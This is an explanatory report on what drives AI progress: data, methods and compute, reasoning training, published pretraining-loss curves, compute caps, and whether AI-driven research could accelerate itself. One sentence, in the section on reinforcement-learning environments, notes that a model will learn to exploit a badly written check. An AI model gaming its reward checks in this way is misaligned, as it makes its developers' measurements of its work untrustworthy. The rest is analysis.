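The estimates for methods are close when they cover only changes to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues credit methods with thousands-fold gains, while Patel and Han credit them with a 3.7-fold gain. Most of the larger figure comes from replacing the LSTM, whereas Patel and Han's oldest recipe was already a Transformer. For changes to the Transformer itself, including mixture of experts, Gundlach and colleagues found a 2.6-fold gain.

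### A comparison with eight billion parameters

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports 64 training runs at Meta with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and one to two trillion tokens. The largest runs used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's and cost about $100,000 each. Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to find out whether ordinary tests can detect a better architecture. These layers mix a little information from the three preceding tokens directly into each token's vector and add less than 0.2 percent to the number of parameters.

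Random variation between runs had hidden the benefit of Canon layers in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, even though those runs used almost 80 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest. The benefit became clear with a trillion tokens. At 8 billion parameters, a Transformer with Canon layers and a related change to its position encoding needed about 30 percent fewer tokens to match the standard version's best MMLU score, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4.

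The study also allows a rough comparison between architecture, tuning and data for models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens.

| Change | Rise in average test score, in points |
|---|---|
| Canon layers and the change to position encoding | 0.8 |
| Allen-Zhu's standard Transformer instead of Nvidia's, on the same text | 2.5 |
| Nemotron-CC instead of DataComp-LM's corpus | 3 |
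| Nemotron-CC instead of FineWeb-Edu | 7 |

The first row is an average over 13 tests, and the others are averages over ten. Allen-Zhu attributes the 2.5-point difference mainly to careful tuning, and the last two rows come from Nvidia's own experiments. The choice of corpus clearly mattered more than this change of architecture, even in models much larger than Patel and Han's. But the table compares a single addition to the architecture with the combined work of several data teams, and other models wrote part of Nemotron-CC's text.

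Standard tests can also miss large differences between architectures. Allen-Zhu trained "linear" models, which replace attention with a memory of fixed size. They matched or beat Transformers on the standard tests but were worse at finding a person's birth year in a passage with only 500 unrelated tokens. An experiment like Patel and Han's, which relies on average scores on such tests, may therefore undervalue some methods.

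### Making more compute usable

In August 2026, Millidge argued that the main purpose of architecture research is to remove the obstacles that stop models from getting larger, rather than to lower the loss at a fixed size. For example, an LSTM must compress all the text it has processed into a state of fixed size, and attention removed that constraint. Mixture of experts raised the limit on total size. The largest standard networks have hundreds of billions of parameters, while the largest mixture-of-experts models have about 10 trillion.

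Some of these methods, such as rescaling the queries and keys in attention, barely affect small models. The scores that compare tokens tend to grow during training, and in large models they can grow until softmax puts almost all the weight on one token and training becomes unstable. Rescaling prevents this, and large models may need it to train at all. But it has little effect on the loss of a small model, so an ablation at that size would show a gain of about 1x, meaning almost no improvement.

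Patel and Han agreed with this interpretation of their result. They thought it would be wrong to conclude that work on models had mattered much less than work on data, because work on models had mainly made more compute usable. Millidge's account also suggests why lines on a scaling graph might diverge. An obstacle usually begins as a slight inefficiency in small models and gets worse as models grow, so removing it brings a gain that grows with compute.

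Gundlach and colleagues found that AdamW was only 1.67 times as efficient as SGD with small batches. But when the batch, the number of passages processed before each update, exceeded 128, they found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD. Developers need large batches to spread the work over many chips, so AdamW may have helped them far more than this measurement indicates. If the old method fails completely at a certain size, no amount of extra compute can make up for it, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined.

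## Reasoning training and the renewed fall in pretraining loss, 2024–2026

The experiments on recipes and corpora covered only pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model whose improvement came mostly from a later stage of training. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems, compared with 12 percent for the earlier GPT-4o.

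### Learning from answers that a program can check

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, but it published few details. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek described how it had trained a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1. The core of the method is a loop:

1. The developer chooses a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a programming task with tests.
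2. The model writes several solutions, including the intermediate steps. They differ because the program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.
3. A checking program gives each solution a reward, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training program compares each reward with the average for that problem.
5. It shifts the parameters so that the tokens of above-average solutions become more probable and those of below-average solutions less probable.

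DeepSeek calculates the strength of the shift for each solution as

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each right solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

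The loop needs no new web text, because the model writes its own training text and the checking program sorts it. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, with this stage alone. Its AIME score rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent, and its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The longer solutions explain part of the gain, because each extra token gives the model another round of computation and the model can use the steps it has already written as notes.

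Reinforcement learning works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts has an 81 percent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it succeeds once in a thousand, the chance is below 2 percent. DeepSeek's results show how much the starting model matters. Reinforcement learning brought a model with 32 billion parameters to 47 percent on the AIME. Another model of that size reached 73 percent without reinforcement learning, after DeepSeek trained it on solutions written by R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

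Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models solved more with many attempts. Nvidia researchers reported soon afterward that much longer training on more varied problems produced solutions that the original models never found.

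### The size of the gain and how it scales

In 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training improved results on tests that reward reasoning about as much as a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a similar compute-equivalent gain, 9.6-fold, for the Transformer. The tenfold figure excludes the extra compute that reasoning models use for each answer.

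The gain also depends on the task. On three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. These measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on these conditions in reinforcement learning. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

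To find out how such training scales, Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU hours on experiments for their 2025 paper "The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs". Pretraining loss follows a power law, but they found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C½ / C)^B).

R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is now the model's ceiling, C½ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For example, a model might start at 30 percent and have a ceiling of 60 percent, with B equal to 1.

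| Compute, relative to C½ | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32.7 |
| 1 | 45.0 |
| 10 | 57.3 |
| 100 | 59.7 |

The first two tenfold increases add about 12 points each, and the third adds only 2. Many details of the recipe, such as how to rescale the rewards, mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling. Using a larger starting model or allowing longer solutions raised the ceiling itself. The curves were regular enough for prediction, and a run of 100,000 GPU hours closely followed the curve the team had fitted to its first half.

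Microsoft AI (2026) designed the training of its model MAI-Thinking-1 for log-linear gains over many thousands of steps, in which each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. This is compatible with Khatri's curve, whose middle part looks almost straight when training is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Steady gains over a long run therefore can't be used to tell how far away the ceiling is.

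### Method, compute or data?

Reasoning training is a method, and most estimates count its gain as software progress. But the basic rule for adjusting a network according to a reward dates from the early 1990s, and Epoch AI's remark that step-by-step reasoning would probably have been wasted on GPT-2 suggests why the rule took so long to become useful for reasoning. It needed a pretrained model that was good enough to produce some right answers by chance, and training such a model takes a great deal of compute and text.

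The later stage also takes compute. DeepSeek reported about 147,000 GPU hours for R1, around 5 percent of what it had used for the underlying model. OpenAI said that o3, o1's successor, took another order of magnitude of training compute. Such increases add relatively little to total compute only while the stage is small. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning 1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning roughly doubles the total. The next hundredfold increase would multiply the total by about 50. dprkay (2026) suspects in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, that reinforcement learning's share of compute is now so high that it may be impossible to double again.

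The loop also needs problems, reliable ways of checking the answers and, for longer tasks, environments. An environment is software in which a model can act, such as a copy of a programming project with its tests. Anthropic uses thousands of them, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures. Much of the money developers pay experts goes into this material. Its quality matters, as it does with text, because a model will learn to exploit a badly written check.

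Environments and checked problems are data in the ordinary sense of the word, though they contain little text, so data still mattered in reasoning training. The results show that a model could improve greatly without more web text once its developer had a strong base model, enough compute and a good supply of problems. Taking away any of these would remove most of the gain, so the tenfold figure can't be credited to one of them alone.

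### OpenAI's loss record

A base model is one that has been pretrained but not yet post-trained. In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same code from the company's own software, which OpenAI keeps out of the training text. Weights & Biases, which sells tools for training models, explains that public tests had become unreliable because their questions, or close variants, often appear in the web text used to train models.

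The table combines some of these losses, as given by 机器之心 and in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with capability scores that Anthropic calculated using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index puts many tests on one scale, much as Ho, Denain and colleagues had done. In Epoch AI's version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

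| Model | Year | Loss of base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | |

GPT-4o and o3 come close to a controlled comparison, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also points out. Their base models predicted code almost equally well, yet o3 scored 22 points higher, so most of that difference must come from what OpenAI did after pretraining. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. Without results from a fourth model that combines GPT-4.5's pretraining with o3's reasoning training, it is unclear whether the two gains would simply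 add up or reinforce each other.

Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and then the loss fell steeply.

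In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 published models, excluding the unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years. The ratio is uncertain because few models came out after the break. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on the fitting method.

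Under standard scaling laws, the fall in pretraining loss should have slowed. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, each doubling of compute removes about 12 percent of the loss above an unavoidable floor. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and a model starts 0.30 above the floor. Its loss falls by 0.066 in the first year, 0.051 in the second and 0.040 in the third, because each year's percentage applies to a smaller remainder. For the fall to speed up, compute has to grow faster than before, or training methods or data have to improve faster.

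### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

The change may partly be an artefact of measurement. With GPT-4o, OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer (the set of rules for cutting text into tokens), and it is unclear whether the published losses correct for this. Suppose an old tokenizer cuts a file into 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 270. If a new one cuts the file into 270 longer tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the total stays at 270 but the average rises to 1.00. An uncorrected switch could therefore have made the flat stretch look flatter by hiding progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

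The philosopher Toby Ord raised two doubts. One was that the shape of the whole curve might be an artefact, which is harder to dismiss because OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. The other was that recent models may do well on this test because developers now train them on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), measured the losses of 19 open models on web text, on code and on a mixture of other text, correcting for differences between tokenizers. The three measures correlated strongly. This makes testing on code seem a less serious problem, though it is not direct evidence about OpenAI's own models.

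If the fall is real, OpenAI may have been catching up after a delay. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another series of LessWrong comments, treats this as the leading explanation. OpenAI had reportedly struggled for about two years to train larger base models. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the combined result of two years of research. According to gw, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated improvements, and then scaled up several times in quick succession with computing power it already had. Large training runs usually last three to four months, which fits the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2.

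A rough calculation lends this some support, assuming that the loss on OpenAI's code responds to effective compute as in the corrected Chinchilla formula. The floor is unknown, so the table uses three possible values. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges the unknown floor as a drawback.

| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute, GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | Average per year |
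|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 0.6 | 39-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 0.7 | 1,000-fold | 6.6-fold |

Notable models' compute budgets had been growing about fourfold a year, and perplexity-based estimates of software progress were around threefold a year. Multiplied together, these rates give 12-fold growth a year, more than any figure in the last column. So OpenAI's pretraining did not improve unusually fast when averaged over the whole period, and the flat years seem more unusual than 2026. The calculation is uncertain because the formula comes from much smaller models and ordinary web text. GPT-4 was also very large for its time, which makes later growth look slower.

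Catching up could explain when OpenAI's loss fell, but not what caused the fall. More compute is an obvious candidate. Assuming a loss floor of 0.6, compute alone would have had to grow about 33-fold to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76. That is possible after a long delay, but OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used for these models.

Better data could instead explain much of the fall in loss. In small experiments, Patel and Han found a larger gain from newer corpora than from newer recipes, and by 2026 developers had added a great deal of code and synthetic text, which should help especially with predicting code. The evidence for better methods is mostly indirect. If an obstacle had kept large training runs from working, as in Millidge's account of architecture research, a small change in method that removed it would let all the other improvements take effect at once. The change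 could then precede a large fall in loss without having caused most of it.

AI systems may also have sped up the research, but the timing limits how much of the early fall in loss they can explain. Any AI help with OpenAI's recipe for a model that appeared around March 2026 must have come mostly from 2025 models. Later models could have benefited more from AI help. The most detailed outside evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerns a different company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

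A speed-up in capability scores is weak evidence for this explanation. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the scores of OpenAI's best models had begun rising about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. The rate for Anthropic's best models roughly doubled only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic began large-scale reasoning training later.

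### Anthropic's loss curve

Two weeks after Pachocki's post, Kaplan published Anthropic's losses. They were measured on different test text from OpenAI's, so only the changes in loss are comparable. The table shows some of the values that 机器之心 reports.

| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
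| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss but score 10.5 points apart, a smaller version of the contrast between GPT-4o and o3. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by about 0.031 a year from there to the unreleased model of November 2026, a much milder acceleration than OpenAI's. These rates mix models of different sizes, since Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier.

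METR compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves in an update to its analysis, summarized in the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR found a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits the view that OpenAI was catching up after a delay of its own. If a new method or help from AI had transformed pretraining everywhere in early 2026, Anthropic's curve should bend more sharply, unless Anthropic had benefited earlier.

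Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often much less. Meta had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, so within two years Anthropic trained far more capable models with less than three times as much compute. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, which he thinks has driven most of the growth in capabilities, though he doesn't separate the effects of methods and data. The figure is for single training runs, and Anthropic still needs enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

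### Why capability scores did not jump

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. If base models improved so much faster in 2026, one would expect the models built on them to do so too. Du (2024) found that pretraining loss predicts performance on a range of tasks, whatever the size of the model or its corpus, and that on some tasks models perform at chance until the loss falls below a threshold.

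Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested a reason in a research note on December 5, 2026. As Techkoll describes it, models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and getting better at this can raise test scores even when the base model hardly changes. The relative contributions of token use and the base model have varied among OpenAI's models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better use of tokens added 13 points to the index in 2025 and better base models added 2, and that these figures were 3 and 12 in 2026. The index would rise by 15 points in both years and would not show that the main source of progress had changed. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews research notes less thoroughly than its reports.

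Ivanov estimated how much capability has grown without any improvement in loss, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. A formula based only on the base model's loss and the release date explained 90 percent of the variation in their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models with equal loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The scores of the best open models overall rose by 13.3 points a year, so improvement at a fixed loss was 52 percent as fast (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent).

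About half of recent progress in open models therefore seems to have come from something other than better pretraining. This includes better reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, and may include tuning to popular tests or training on the answers of stronger closed models. It is uncertain whether the split is the same for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Larsen and colleagues add that nobody knows how much more post-training could achieve without better base models, though they find it plausible that current ones are already good enough for large further gains.

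Pachocki had proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and the three caveats from Kaplan that 机器之心 reports are mainly about this use. First, loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit might have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Second, developers could make their losses look worse with almost no commercial harm, for example by ending pretraining with a different learning-rate schedule, because customers don't pay for low loss. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, but could still be extremely capable. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push developers toward smaller base models with more intensive reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier.

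If developers can replace some pretraining with reinforcement learning, the share of progress due to each partly reflects how developers chose to divide their spending between them.

### The figures that are missing

The most useful missing graph is one Raschka asked for, showing OpenAI's losses against training compute instead of dates. If GPT-6.2 took 30 times as much compute as GPT-5.2, that would explain most of the steep fall, but if it took only three times as much, most of the fall must have come from better methods or data. Separate compute totals for pretraining and reinforcement learning would show how much of the gain from reasoning came from additional compute.

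Compute figures alone can't separate the effect of better recipes from that of growing scale, which makes some recipes more valuable. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes two calculations that a developer could make and publish. Suppose the developer trained its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ operations and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. The first calculation is the ordinary compute-equivalent gain. If the 2025 recipe's scaling curve shows that matching the new model would take 10²⁶ operations, the gain is about 3.3-fold.

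For the second calculation, the developer trains a smaller model with the 2026 recipe and only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 recipe would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the gain at the old scale is 2.5-fold, and the rest of the 3.3-fold gain appears only at the larger training scale. These numbers are invented, but developers already run the small experiments that such scaling curves require.

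Neither calculation separates the effect of methods from that of text. To separate them, a developer would also have to train the old recipe on the new corpus and the new recipe on the old one, as Patel and Han did at a tiny scale. Without such experiments, it would help to know how many distinct tokens each model was trained on, how often they were repeated, and how much of the text was code or came from other models. Measuring every base model's loss per character instead of per token, on several kinds of text, would answer most of Ord's doubts.

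Developers have commercial reasons to withhold these figures. Pachocki wrote that even the losses help competitors see more clearly where OpenAI stands. Competitors would learn much more about how to build a model from its compute budget and corpus than from its loss.

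## Consequences for catching up, compute limits and automated research

Whether progress comes mainly from data, compute or methods affects how quickly a follower can match a leading developer. It also affects whether limits on compute would hold back new methods, and whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips.

### How quickly followers catch up

Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026. Patel (2026) takes this short gap as evidence that data is the main driver of progress in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A competitor can send a leading model many questions through its public interface and train on the answers. This passes on much of what the leading model learned from its data, but it doesn't reveal the developer's hyperparameters, training tricks or small changes to the architecture.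 Patel argues that if those accounted for most of the progress, catching up would be harder than it is.

Patel also doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of text. A person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Making the models larger can't close this gap. By Chinchilla's formula, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth of the text to reach the same loss, or about a seventh by the corrected formula.

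Patel's broad definition of "data" includes reinforcement learning, because the developer uses compute to find correct solutions and then trains the model on them. The definition therefore covers much of what other writers count as method or compute. This makes the claim easier to defend but less informative about what a developer trying to catch up needs.

Distillation clearly works. DeepSeek got a much better small model by training it on R1's solutions than by training it with reinforcement learning. The inference from the four-month gap is weaker, because followers can also copy many methods by reading about them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traces the pretraining methods used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 to the papers that introduced them. DeepSeek introduced only 5 of the 17 methods listed for DeepSeek-V3. Secret methods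 are harder to copy, but nobody outside the leading companies knows how much they contribute.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks that general software progress makes it less surprising that DeepSeek came close to o1 within months, especially if DeepSeek also used a lot of distillation. Ho cites Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and argues that distillation doesn't fully explain how Chinese developers keep up. A rough calculation supports this. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated software progress of about sixfold a year after excluding models known to be distilled, though the estimate may still include some distillation that developers didn't disclose. At that rate, a developer four months behind the leader needs only about 55 percent of the leader's compute to match it.

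The gap also depends on what one measures. DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the frontier, according to the weekly newsletter Transformer (*GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, 2026). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model in October scored about as well on cybersecurity tests as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier.

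Methods whose benefits grow with scale make it harder for developers with less compute to catch up. In Gundlach and colleagues' fits, a developer with ten times a rival's compute had a loss 14 percent closer to the unavoidable floor when both used LSTMs, and 19 percent closer when both used Transformers. Google published the Transformer for anyone to use, but the design increased the advantage of developers with more compute. Better data filtering has the opposite effect, since it helps small models more than large ones.

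The developer with the most compute can keep its lead by being first to reach each new level of capability, even if followers are only a short time behind. Followers can cheaply match earlier models by training on a stronger model's answers (distillation), using published methods and filtering their training text, but distillation can't take them past the model they learn from.

### Whether limits on compute would slow the discovery of methods

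Governments that want to slow AI development, or just a rival's, can restrict access to chips. These restrictions would work less well if researchers could keep finding better methods with little compute, because those methods would lower the compute needed for a given capability.

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 pretraining methods used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their direct predecessors. For each method, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments in the original paper and estimated the speed of the hardware. The table gives some examples.

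| Method | Purpose | Operations in the paper's experiments | Hardware speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits words into tokens | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | Replaces recurrence with attention | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Rescales the numbers between layers more simply | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Arranges attention to suit GPU memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
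| ZeRO | Spreads the training of a large model over many GPUs | Negligible | 50,000 |

A quarter of the methods used a negligible number of operations, often because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Testing them can still require a lot of hardware for a short time, as it did for ZeRO, which is why Barnett measured hardware as well as operations.

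About half of the 36 methods would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute. About half would also have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, GPUs that each perform about 1,000 trillion operations per second. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of methods dramatically, and that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

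New methods are using more computing power. Excluding methods that used negligible compute, the number of operations per method grew 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval, 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold a year. The computing power that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the trend. If the trend continues, a typical new method in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s, and tighter caps on computing power would then exclude many more methods than in the past. Developers used 10 to 100 times those amounts for their leading models in 2025.

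Barnett's figures probably understate how much compute research uses. They leave out unpublished failed experiments, later tests at larger scales, secret work at closed companies and all of post-training. But they also measure what researchers used when compute was plentiful. Under a cap, researchers would probably run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner.

Counting the methods also gives each one equal weight, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer and Chinchilla's way of dividing compute between model size and training data account for most of the gain from methods in large models. The Transformer would have fit under either cap. DeepMind's training run for Chinchilla alone took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, almost 15,000 times as many as all the experiments in the Transformer paper, although smaller experiments might have revealed the same rule.

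Researchers with little compute can propose new methods, but they can't reliably tell which are worth using. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted by Epoch AI). Other ideas look useless until models are large.

A strict cap on training compute would also remove much of the benefit of existing methods that depend on scale, since their largest gains come in large training runs. This would be true even if the cap did little to stop people from inventing new methods.

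### Research by AI and the threshold of 1

At leading developers, AI agents already write code, fix software and run experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue (UK AI Security Institute, *Technical primer*, 2026). Better models can do more of the research, which can produce even better models. With a fixed stock of chips, this feedback loop could speed up or slow down, depending on the returns to research, usually written r.

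The parameter r relates software efficiency to cumulative research. When cumulative research doubles, efficiency is multiplied by 2^r, so it doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, the number of chips never changes, and doubling software efficiency doubles the speed at which the systems work. Suppose also that the first doubling of cumulative research takes 12 months. The next doubling requires twice as much new research, but the AI systems now work 2^r times as fast. To keep the arithmetic simple, in the table their speed changes only at the end of each doubling.

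| r | Gain in efficiency per doubling | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 2-fold | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 4-fold | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |

If the value is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI systems improve. Above 1, doublings get faster until something else limits progress. Writers call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

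Researchers often estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency triples each year while research inputs double, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. Published estimates lie on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain. Many assume that efficiency triples each year. Replacing this with Ho's guess of a tenfold increase would roughly double each of those estimates and make an explosion look much more likely.

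### A compute bottleneck and a reply

Ho argued in February 2026 that such estimates overstate the contribution of research effort. If part of the measured progress came from using a few scale-dependent methods with ever more training compute, that part required no new ideas and would stop if the number of chips stayed fixed. An r calculated from past progress would therefore be too high for a period in which research speeds up but training compute doesn't.

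AI researchers might get around this bottleneck by discovering methods that bring large gains at the same training compute, or many small gains that add up. They could also improve the data, for example by building better environments for reinforcement learning, which may depend less on scale. Ho thinks such large gains are probably hard to find, since people would otherwise have found more of them already. Ho considers an explosion less likely than before but still possible, and has put the chance of an acceleration as extreme as 100,000-fold software progress in a year at about 15 percent.

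Davidson accepted the argument in November but thinks the effect is small. Suppose a company discovers mixture of experts when its largest training run takes 10²² operations. If it measures the gain only after its runs have grown a thousandfold, the result includes a large benefit from the added compute. But if a company compares its recipes every few months, its reference recipe already contains the earlier methods. When those methods become more valuable with scale, both recipes benefit, so the measured difference doesn't include that gain. Only the newest methods can inflate the result, and they inflate it little because compute grows little between measurements.

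Davidson's invented figures show how large the correction could be even with yearly measurements. The new recipe's gain was about 3.3-fold at the new scale and 2.5-fold at the old one. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller gain is 76 percent of the larger. Estimates of r lie so close to the threshold of 1 that even a modest correction can change the answer. This one would lower an r of 1.5 to about 1.1, which is still above the threshold, but it would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9.

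The reply applies best to measurements inside AI companies. Ho's objection still applies to public estimates, which often cover many years in which compute budgets grew enormously. Davidson can only guess how companies calculate their gains and asks them to publish the figures. Frequent measurement also can't show whether researchers would keep finding equally good methods if their largest experiments stopped growing.

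A shortage of data could slow the loop too, because a model might need records of people doing every kind of job. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that this would delay the acceleration rather than stop it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports these figures:

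| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Growth of scores on Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval, 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the same scores | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower result with all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

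Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. The team tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, which would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic's redactions keep readers from checking much of the reasoning.

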